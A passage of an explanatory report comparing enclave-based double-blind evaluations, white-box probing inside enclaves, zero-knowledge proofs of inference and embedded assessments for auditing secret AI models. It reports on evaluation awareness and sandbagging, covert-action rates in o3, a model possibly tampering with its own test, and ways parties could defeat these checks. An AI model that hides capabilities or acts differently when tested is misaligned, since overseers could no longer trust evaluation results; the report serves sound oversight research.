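2. One of them rents an enclave with a GPU (the type of processor that does most of a model's arithmetic) and starts it with the agreed software. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
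3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this when the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real model or test, along with its code, and blacks out whatever it wants to hide.
6. Each party downloads the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts call only operations on the allow-list. It then approves or rejects the code.
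7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The enclave then shuts down. The developer approves the test before anyone knows the score, so it can't look at a result before deciding whether to release it, as it could in OpenMined's 2023 guide. It can still refuse a test at the sixth step, and if it rented the machine, it can switch the machine off partway through, but without seeing how the model is doing.

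### The 2024 trial

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and OpenMined tried an early version of the method in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used no secret models or tests. GPT-2, whose weights are public, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

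Anthropic and AISI each set up a PySyft server with its own asset and a fake copy of it. A researcher used the fake copies to write the test. After both organisations reviewed and signed the code, their servers sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the researcher who had started the job received the result. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's memory encryption with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

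The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the machines and the rest, about 96%, on discussion and review. They were agreeing on only five rows of public data, and the same step would presumably take much longer with real secrets and with lawyers and security staff to satisfy. Participants also said the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

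The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in a shared enclave, but the researcher could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial had missed the central milestone of having two organisations protect assets that really were confidential.

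### The 2026 Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller Gemini models, in enclaves on Google Cloud. The testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google, OpenMined and their partners describe the pilots as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

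AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first comprehensive industry-standard test of the risk and reliability of AI products. MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts were meant to elicit hate speech and help with cyberattacks, violent crime, self-harm, and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

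For the AVERI test, the team rented a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that had Intel's memory encryption and one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in, decrypted the model's answers when they came out, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

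AVERI therefore received the model's written answers, although the diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave. An API returns the same kind of output, so the pilot protected the test without giving AVERI a deeper view of the model. In principle, evaluators could also use an enclave to study activations.

### What the 2026 paper concedes

The paper was written entirely by people from the five organisations that took part, and it reports little that an outsider could check. It omits the benchmark scores and the number of prompts the evaluators used. Readers can't tell from it how safely the model behaved, or whether it gave the same answers in the enclave as through Google's ordinary API. The paper also gives two different version numbers for the benchmark, 1.0 and 1.4.

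The paper also says that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, a figure taken from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. The enclave may well be that efficient, but the paper reports no measurements from the pilots to confirm it.

The most important concession was that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. Gemini relies on some proprietary operations that public libraries don't contain, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work. As a result, the allow-list, which gives an evaluator confidence that hidden code can't send its questions out, did not cover all of the code. For the parts it didn't cover, AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software to block any leak, and on Google not to have written code that would leak the questions. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew about the gap and accepted the arrangement.

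Outsiders also couldn't fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and the measurements that a correct version should produce, and an external party has validated the build process. But the process uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can build an identical copy to confirm the measurements.

In the pilots, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. Google had also developed the model and ran the cloud, so it was checking the enclave that was supposed to hide AVERI's prompts from Google. The 2024 team had used verification services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA, and noted that anyone the parties trusted could run one. An evaluator who suspected Google would want an independent organisation to do the checking.

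Even so, the pilots gave AVERI better protection than an API would have. With an API, one careless logging setting at Google could put the prompts into a future training set. In the enclave, someone at Google would have had to hide a leak in the uninspected code or tamper with the verification service. The pilots therefore protected strongly against accidental contamination but less so against a developer determined to cheat.

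The protection matters more when the test is more sensitive, and Isaac and colleagues suggest using the method for cybersecurity evaluations and tests by government bodies. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could catch a highly capable model interfering with its own test. If the model altered its weights or the software around it, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But they describe the enclave measuring each layer of software as it loads. It would miss a later change unless it kept measuring itself while it ran, and they don't explain how it would do that.

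The research model would be a harder case than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in other ways. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a June 2025 preview of the Gemini model, so outsiders had been able to test it for more than a year when Google announced the pilots. An unreleased model may contain methods that competitors haven't seen, so its developer would have more reason to black out code and worry about any leak.

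It would probably be much larger as well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 of the GPUs that the AVERI pilot used just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that such clusters could leak proprietary details through the timing of messages between GPUs, and called for research on the problem. But both teams found that computing speed was a smaller obstacle than getting people to agree. The 2026 paper names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and an evaluator would face both again with each new developer.

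## The case for letting evaluators study a model's internals inside an enclave

The Gemini pilots kept both the model and the test private, but the evaluators still judged the model by its outputs. According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, argued in a brief on the EU's AI Act that black-box testing is not thorough enough. The think tank said evaluators should combine it with de facto white-box and outside-the-box access. An enclave could provide the white-box access. The evaluator would run experiments on the model's internals, and only approved findings would leave the machine.

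### What a score can hide

Suppose the research model scores 20% on a test of breaking into computer networks. It may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but answer badly because something in the prompt indicates that it is being tested. The overseer can't tell which from the score alone.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states that black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms, or hazardous knowledge that a developer tried and failed to remove. The evaluator METR acknowledged the first limitation when it warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group.

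Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, focuses on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently. A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it is probably being tested. Anthropic found this at a rate of 0.8% in Claude Mythos Preview, but its tools for reading activations found unwritten signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5%. In 1,000 test runs at those rates, someone reading the chain of thought would notice 8 cases and miss 65. The higher figure depends on the accuracy of these tools, which may raise false alarms.

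Awareness also seems to change behaviour. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted such reasoning from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning, so the experiment supports giving evaluators more than an ordinary API. But it didn't require access to activations, and a developer could offer the same editing remotely.

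Apollo Research also points out that the EU's code of practice already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators. It wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the developer can show they don't need it.

### What each signal is for

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design that Pour Demain set out in a white paper. The design gives evaluators four kinds of limited access to a model's internals.

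Activation capture records a layer's activations, which an evaluator can use to train a probe, a small formula that looks for a pattern. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer for one token (a word or word fragment), a linear probe computes a score

s = **w** · **h** + b,

where training sets **w** and b so that the score is high for one kind of example, such as deliberately wrong answers, and low for another, such as honest mistakes. High scores throughout the research model's hacking test would suggest sandbagging. They wouldn't prove it, because the probe may have learned some other difference between the two sets of examples.

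Steering helps rule that out. The evaluator changes the activations while the model runs, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a direction linked to some property and α sets the strength and sign of the change. If weakening the direction linked to tests raised the hacking score from 20% to 50%, the evaluator would have found ability that the ordinary test missed. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic weakened such directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the evaluator should also try pushes of the same size in random directions.

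Input gradients show which parts of a prompt most affect an output. An evaluator can use them to guide a search for the trigger of a hidden behaviour, which they might never find by guessing prompts one at a time.

Expert routing exists only in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The cloud company Vultr says that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time. A record of which experts ran could show that the model sends chemistry questions it refuses to the same experts as chemistry questions it answers. That would be only weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge to answer the refused questions, because an expert may specialise in something other than a subject.

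### An interface for experiments and a filtered exit

Evaluators can't simply attach their usual tools to a program in an enclave. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference explains that enclaves disable breakpoints, traces and counters, which engineers normally use to watch a program run. Anyone who could pause the program and read its memory could copy the weights. *INTCC* (2026), a paper on interactive work inside enclaves, cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that unrestricted debugging makes it almost impossible to protect what an enclave holds.

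The conference proposal therefore adds two components to the enclave. The first, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", gives evaluators a standard way to request signals from the model without receiving its raw parameters. The second, egress control, consists of rules and filters that limit what information may leave the enclave. Tlaie and Farrell had already considered bandwidth limits and output filters for the same purpose in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

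For the research model, an inspection might run like this.

1. The evaluator sends encrypted prompts to the enclave and asks the interface to record activations at a layer about halfway through the model.
2. The enclave runs the prompts and trains a probe on the recordings, which stay inside.
3. The evaluator requests the probe's scores on the hacking test.
4. The exit filter checks that the scores have the agreed format, rounds them, and adds their size to a running total.
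5. If the total is within the agreed limit, the filter releases the scores, and the enclave deletes the recordings.

The running total matters because requests that look harmless individually can together reveal all of **h**. An evaluator could choose **w** so that the probe returns the first number in **h**, then the second, and so on until they had copied the whole list.

In the double-blind protocol, both sides agree on the code before it runs. This is hard to do for research on a model's internals, because a researcher often needs one result to choose the next experiment. *INTCC* proposes a way to let people work interactively in an enclave. The system treats the user as untrusted and checks at run time that their operations follow the rules. The paper deals with cloud computing in general, and an AI evaluation would still need rules that distinguish a useful experiment from an attempt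 to copy the model.

### How much information leaves

An illustrative calculation shows why the filter would return probe scores and not recordings. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, stored at 2 bytes each. For a million tokens, the raw activations come to

8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3 terabytes.

A probe that returns one 2-byte number per token produces 2 megabytes, about 655,000 times less.

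The size of a file limits how much information it can carry. A model of this shape might have 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The raw activations are more than nine times that size, so an output limit high enough to release them could not rule out the theft of the entire model. If each test released 2 megabytes, an evaluator would need 70,000 tests to extract all the weights.

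But a file's size doesn't measure how much it reveals. Suppose one step in a layer multiplies its input **x** by an 8,192-by-8,192 table of weights W to produce **y** = W**x**. An evaluator who sees **x** and **y** for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens can solve for all 67 million weights, apart from rounding errors. A terabyte of activations from a single repeated prompt would reveal far less. A cap on volume also does little to protect training methods, because 2 megabytes can hold thousands of sentences describing them.

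### Where to put the machine

The conference proposal offers three ways to deploy the hardware, each distributing trust differently, so that as many developers as possible will take part. The machine's location matters because enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). There are three possible sites for inspecting the research model.

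| Site | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centre | The interface and exit filter, to stop the evaluator extracting secrets | The developer, not to tamper with a machine in its own building |
| A building run by the evaluator or a government | The host, not to attack hardware that holds the weights | The enclave, to run the developer's code as agreed |
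| A data centre run by a third party | The operator, not to attack the machine or help the evaluator do so | The operator, not to attack the machine or help the developer do so |

The developer would probably prefer the first site, since the weights never leave its premises. The third site spreads trust more evenly only if its operator is independent. The Gemini pilots ran on Google's own cloud, so they were much like the first.

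### The GLM-5.1 test

In 2026 Pour Demain tested whether this kind of inspection is fast enough to be practical. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting, supplied the platform. Pour Demain read the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK government's AI institute.

McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, report that the enclave's protection increased running time by 33% to 38% when vllm-lens was attached, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Their table labels only the 33.4% figure as GLM-5.1. The 38.3% figure appears to come from a different setup, which they don't identify.

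The extra time comes from communication between the computer's main processor (the CPU) and its GPUs. A GPU does arithmetic at full speed in protected mode, but the machine has to encrypt data passing between the CPU and GPU and copy it through a staging area. Each token requires hundreds of GPU instructions. Normally vLLM, the program that runs the model, records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction from the CPU per token, so the delay hardly matters.

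vllm-lens can't use these recordings. It works by adding small pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer runs, and a replay skips that code. The CPU must therefore send every instruction separately and incur the delay each time. To confirm the cause, the testers turned off the recordings without attaching vllm-lens. Protection then added 33.1% in the unidentified setup, close to the 38.3% with the tool attached.

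These percentages compare protected and unprotected runs of the same software, so they leave out the time lost by turning off the recordings. In the unidentified setup, a job took 0.445 seconds with recordings and no protection, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens and no protection, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens and protection. The last job took nearly five times as long as the first, and most of the added time did not come from the enclave. At that rate, four days of testing would take almost 20. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recordings only for the layers under inspection, which would recover some of the time.

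The overhead in ordinary use also varies more than the 5% to 7% range suggests. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), another Tinfoil study, measured added delays per token from about 1% to more than 100% on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The delay was smallest with software adapted to protected mode and largest when the machine handled few requests at once. Training ran 18% to 32% slower, which matters to evaluators who want to fine-tune a model inside the enclave.

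### What remains unproven

The test gave good evidence that the method can run at a tolerable speed on a very large model. But the model, GLM-5.1, was not secret. TextCortex's *GLM-5.1 EU Deployment* describes it as an open-weight model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download and use it. The test therefore gave little evidence that the controls would stop an evaluator from stealing a secret model. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but they report no attempts to defeat them.

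The hardware also had a gap. Verma and Drean explain that, in protected mode, chips of the H200's generation do not encrypt data on the links between GPUs. When a model is split across eight GPUs, its intermediate results cross those links, so someone with physical access might be able to read them. Blackwell chips encrypt the links.

Researchers disagree about how ready enclaves are for the largest models. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell still regarded them as unproven for models with billions of parameters. The conference proposal calls the underlying technology production-ready but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested, perhaps in a small pilot facility. *AViD Workshop 2026* says current systems are typically unsuitable for practical large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. GLM-5.1 is too small to resolve the disagreement,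 since its weights take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single eight-GPU machine.

A commercial developer would also have to add the interface to its own secret code, and the evaluator would have to trust that a request for layer 40 returned layer 40. Attestation shows that the code hasn't changed, but not that it labels the layers correctly.

The signals can reveal the design the developer wants to hide. The length of an activation list gives the network's width, the number of places to attach a probe suggests how many layers it has, and routing records show how many experts it uses. The interface could hide these details by returning only probe scores and giving layers arbitrary names. But Anthropic's staff had full access to their own model when they found signs of awareness that Mythos Preview had not put in writing, and nobody has shown that outsiders could find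 as much through such a restricted interface.

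## The case for mathematical proofs instead of trusted hardware

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as timing. With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to trust the chip maker, because the developer can run the test on any machines and attach a file showing that the arithmetic was correct.

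In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) argues that mathematical proofs are the only evidence that relies solely on cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone can check them at any later time without the weights. An old hardware attestation is no longer reliable evidence if the chip's keys leak.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment binds a developer to a particular set of weights without revealing them. The developer feeds its weights W and a long random number r into a hash function H and publishes the result, c = H(W, r). Nobody can work back from c to the weights, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. The developer can't find different weights that produce the same c. Systems for large models build c from many small hashes arranged in a Merkle tree, which lets the developer reveal one piece of the secret and keep the rest hidden.

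The developer must then convince the evaluator of a fact about W without revealing W. A classic illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who suspects that they are identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. His friend, who can see the colours, tells him whether he swapped them, and she is right every time. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. He becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns which ball is red.

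Cryptographers require such a procedure to have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error. This is 1/2²⁰ after twenty rounds with the balls, and Solberg gives 1/2¹⁰³ for the interactive form of his Sable system. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced everything it saw without the prover's help. The colour-blind man knows when he swapped the balls, so he could write a perfect record of the game by himself, which means the record can't contain the colours.

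The Fiat–Shamir method lets a developer produce a proof as a file that anyone can check, without exchanging messages with an evaluator. The developer derives each random challenge from a hash of everything in the proof so far, so it can't choose the challenge. A dishonest developer could still retry until it got a favorable one, so designers make the chance of cheating successfully on each attempt extremely small.

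### An audit by proof

Suppose the research model runs commands on the company's machines, and the developer claims the model can recognise commands that would destroy data. The evaluator has 1,000 commands, each labelled safe or destructive, and the model must classify at least 950 correctly to pass.

1. The developer publishes the commitment c.
2. The evaluator sends the commands q₁ to q₁₀₀₀ and the correct labels k₁ to k₁₀₀₀.
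3. The developer runs the model on each command. Write f(W, q) for the label that a model with weights W gives to command q.
4. The developer produces a proof that it knows W and r for which c = H(W, r) and f(W, qᵢ) = kᵢ for at least 950 values of i.
5. The evaluator checks the proof against c, the commands, the labels and the pass mark.

The developer fixes the model's weights before it receives the test questions, so it cannot tune the model to the test. The evaluator learns that the model passed, but not its weights, individual answers or exact score.

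A model's architecture is harder to hide than its weights, because the evaluator has to know the function f to check a statement about it, and f describes the network's layers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Song's rival design is meant to hide both, but Song leaves hiding across different kinds of architecture to later work.

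The developer also sees the test, because the developer has to run it. The evaluator could withhold the correct labels and grade the model's answers itself, but then the developer would have to reveal those answers. Either way, the evaluator can't safely reuse the questions on the developer's next model.

### Turning a neural network into a circuit

Proof systems work on arithmetic circuits, which are long lists of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime p. Arithmetic modulo p wraps around like a clock with p hours, so a total that reaches p starts again from zero.

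Most of a language model's arithmetic suits this format. Suppose a layer multiplies two 8,192-by-8,192 tables, W and X, and the developer claims the result is Y. Redoing the multiplication takes about 550 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers **s** and check whether Y**s** = W(X**s**), which takes about 200 million. If Y is wrong anywhere, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/p. The sum-check protocol, which *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) lists as the technique for these layers, applies a similar idea to secret tables. It reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value at a random point, which the developer can prove from its commitment.

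Rounding is more awkward. To multiply 0.137 by 0.25 with whole numbers, a circuit might scale both by 1,000 and compute 137 × 250 = 34,250. It then divides by 1,000 and rounds down to 34 to return to the original scale. The developer proves this step by supplying a remainder and showing that 34,250 = 34 × 1,000 + 250. The developer must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 999, because otherwise it could claim almost any answer and choose a remainder to fit. A large model needs billions of these range checks.

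The circuit must also keep its totals below p, because an equation that is false for ordinary integers can still hold modulo p. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because numbers of that size are fast to process. But the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 537 million, so Solberg attaches limits to every step. Older systems such as zkLLM use far larger primes, which allow larger totals but make each operation slower.

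Non-linear functions have no short formula in additions and multiplications. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a circuit has to break each number into bits to find its sign. For softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, systems precompute a table of inputs and outputs and prove that each step matches a row.

Softmax is slow to prove because a model applies it to comparisons between pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed proofs for 512 tokens on four models with between one and two billion weights. Softmax took 56% to 64% of the time, while the main matrix multiplications took only 4 to 6 seconds in total.

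For one 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-weight model, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups, too many to fit in either the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes the intermediate values it has no room to store.

### The largest models proved so far

Early proof-based audits dealt with much smaller networks. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that proves facts about a model's training and data without revealing the data or the weights. It worked on an image classifier and a recommendation model, and it can support audits such as checks for copyright violations.

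Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework for running such audits as a repeatable procedure. On a workstation with 48 gigabytes of memory, they generated proofs for image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights in just under 8 seconds each. The time hardly changed with size because their software padded every circuit to the same length, so the result doesn't show that proofs for larger models are fast.

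Proofs for language models followed quickly. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that generates a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU, according to Solberg. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM taking 388 seconds to generate a proof for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check it. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for models with tens of billions of weights as computationally prohibitive.

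Two systems published in November 2026 have made that judgement out of date, at least for short texts. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | Credit-scoring network, 7,800 weights | 0.74 seconds for one input | 0.15 seconds | Workstation with 48 GB |
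| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one CPU core | At most 188 GB, plus one GPU |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | About 290 GB, plus one GPU |

Solberg puts FlashProve's memory use lower, at about 260 gigabytes. Maverick is among the largest language models whose inference anyone has proved, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Proving a model that used all 400 billion would take far more computation. Infobae, citing Anthropic's technical report, says that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. A start-up called Attestable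 reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, but it has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

Sable is fast, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. He recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

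FlashProve hides the weights. In its main benchmark it proved only one output token per request, but that is enough for the audit of the research model, which needs only a "safe" or "destructive" label. At 110 tokens per second, proving 1,000 full-length requests would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and a computer checking 24 at a time could verify them all in roughly 15 minutes. The developer would first need about 39 minutes to commit to a model of Maverick's size, but one commitment would cover about 16 million requests.

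Generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, according to Help Net Security. A company would struggle to do this for every reply but could do it for an occasional test. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full proofs make most sense for audits on demand.

The test of hacking skill would be much harder to prove. A model that breaks into a practice network may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, but FlashProve handles only 1,024. Sable has proved a single text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. It took 253 seconds to prove the same number of tokens split into four separate texts, so the longer context increased the proving time by 57%.

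### Proving only a sample

A developer can cut the cost by committing to every step of a computation and then proving a few steps chosen at random. If a fraction σ of the steps is wrong and the evaluator checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Ten checks catch the fraud 99.9% of the time when half the steps are wrong, but only 18% of the time when 2% are wrong.

Random checks work best against cheating that corrupts nearly every step, such as substituting a cheaper model. Song, an independent researcher, uses default settings that accept a reply even if just under half of the computation is wrong. They still require 315 samples, because a dishonest developer could retry the proof in private until the random choices missed the bad steps. Lowering the permitted error to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples to 2,073. Song has produced such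 proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but has not finished the mathematical argument that the latest version keeps the weights secret.

Song also describes a method by Lim and Yong that proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds. The method picks three of those five at random from the model's interior, so it would catch a single falsified interior block only about 2% of the time. Lim and Yong also don't claim the method is zero-knowledge.

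*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method. The developer commits to the whole computation, then opens a few random paths through the network, from the output back to the input, and the evaluator recomputes the values along them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a full proof. But every proof contains some of the model's weights, so the developer of a secret model would have to limit the number of proofs or reject the method.

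The evaluator could instead sample whole questions. Suppose the research model labels 940 commands correctly and the developer falsifies ten more answers to reach the pass mark. The developer commits to all 1,000 answers, and the evaluator demands full proofs for 50 of them, which gives it about a 40% chance of picking at least one false answer. For a 99% chance it would need about 370 proofs, so sampling saves less than two-thirds of the work when the result is this close to the pass mark.

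### Hiding the test as well

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets, but the evaluator still has to hand over its questions. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can protect both sides without an enclave.

In multi-party computation, each side splits its secrets into random-looking shares. On a clock face with 100 hours, a weight of 7 might become 52 for the developer and 55 for the evaluator. Neither share reveals anything alone, but they add up to 107, which is 7 on the clock. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties must exchange messages, because the product mixes one party's shares with the other's. They do this throughout the model and combine their shares only at the end, to reveal the score. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of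 the method's overhead to this communication.

Homomorphic encryption needs much less back-and-forth between the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the encrypted text without being able to read it and returns encrypted answers that only the evaluator can decrypt. This works because the encryption preserves arithmetic. For example, combining the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 in the right way gives the encrypted form of 7. But each operation adds a little random noise, and the developer has to do a lot of extra computation to clear it before it makes the answer unreadable.

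Both methods keep the questions secret, but their basic versions don't prove that the developer used the committed weights, so the evaluator would also need a proof or some other check. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one such combination, Priveri, which splits the computation among parties that must not collude and adds hidden test inputs to catch deviations. It took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, but its guarantee is statistical.

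*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* says that homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude too slow for language models and that multi-party communication scales poorly with model size. It suggests running the model in an enclave and using these methods only for small, sensitive steps such as adding up scores. For a model the size of the research model, the evaluator therefore still has to choose between an enclave that hides the evaluator's questions and a proof that doesn't require trusting the chip maker.

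### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof describes the whole-number version of the model, while the developer normally uses a floating-point version. Floating-point results can change with the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and one different word can change everything after it. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version of Maverick picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies would match for 100 tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position.

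The two versions may still be about equally capable. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Rare behaviour could differ without changing those averages much, so an evaluator would want to run its safety tests on both versions. The developer could also use the whole-number version for real work, but would then have to accept any loss of accuracy.

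Song worries about a subtler leak. If rounding determines whether a developer can prove an ordinary reply, each failure reveals something about the model's hidden activations. Song's design avoids this by checking that each floating-point step falls within an agreed margin of error, but this also lets a dishonest developer cheat within that margin.

Scaramuzza and colleagues concede that a proof shifts trust rather than eliminating it. The evaluator must trust the mathematics, and some popular proof systems would fail against a large quantum computer, though those built on hashes are probably safer. The evaluator must also trust the software. Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited flaws in Google's proof code to forge a proof about a quantum computation.

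Anthropic and its collaborators tried to reduce this risk by writing FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They supply a slow verifier with formal guarantees and a fast one without them, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all match, according to Help Net Security. The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug there shouldn't let a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could expose the developer's weights. Infobae reports that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

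Even a flawless proof would show only that the committed model got at least 950 answers right. The 1,000 commands might be too easy, or might not test for the kind of mistake that matters most. The developer could also commit to a cautious model, prove its score and give the engineers a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. One of their remedies is hardware attestation of the running service, which would make the evaluator depend on the chip maker again.

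## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, usually at desks in its building. Evaluators working there could find out things that no proof can show, such as whether anyone read last night's monitoring alerts. They also learn far more than the answer to one agreed question, so the developer has to trust them to keep most of it secret.

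*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy research group GovAI and its partners, argues that the risks of internal models justify this much access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also calls for periodic outside assessment of internal AI use across the industry.

### What evaluators can see only from inside

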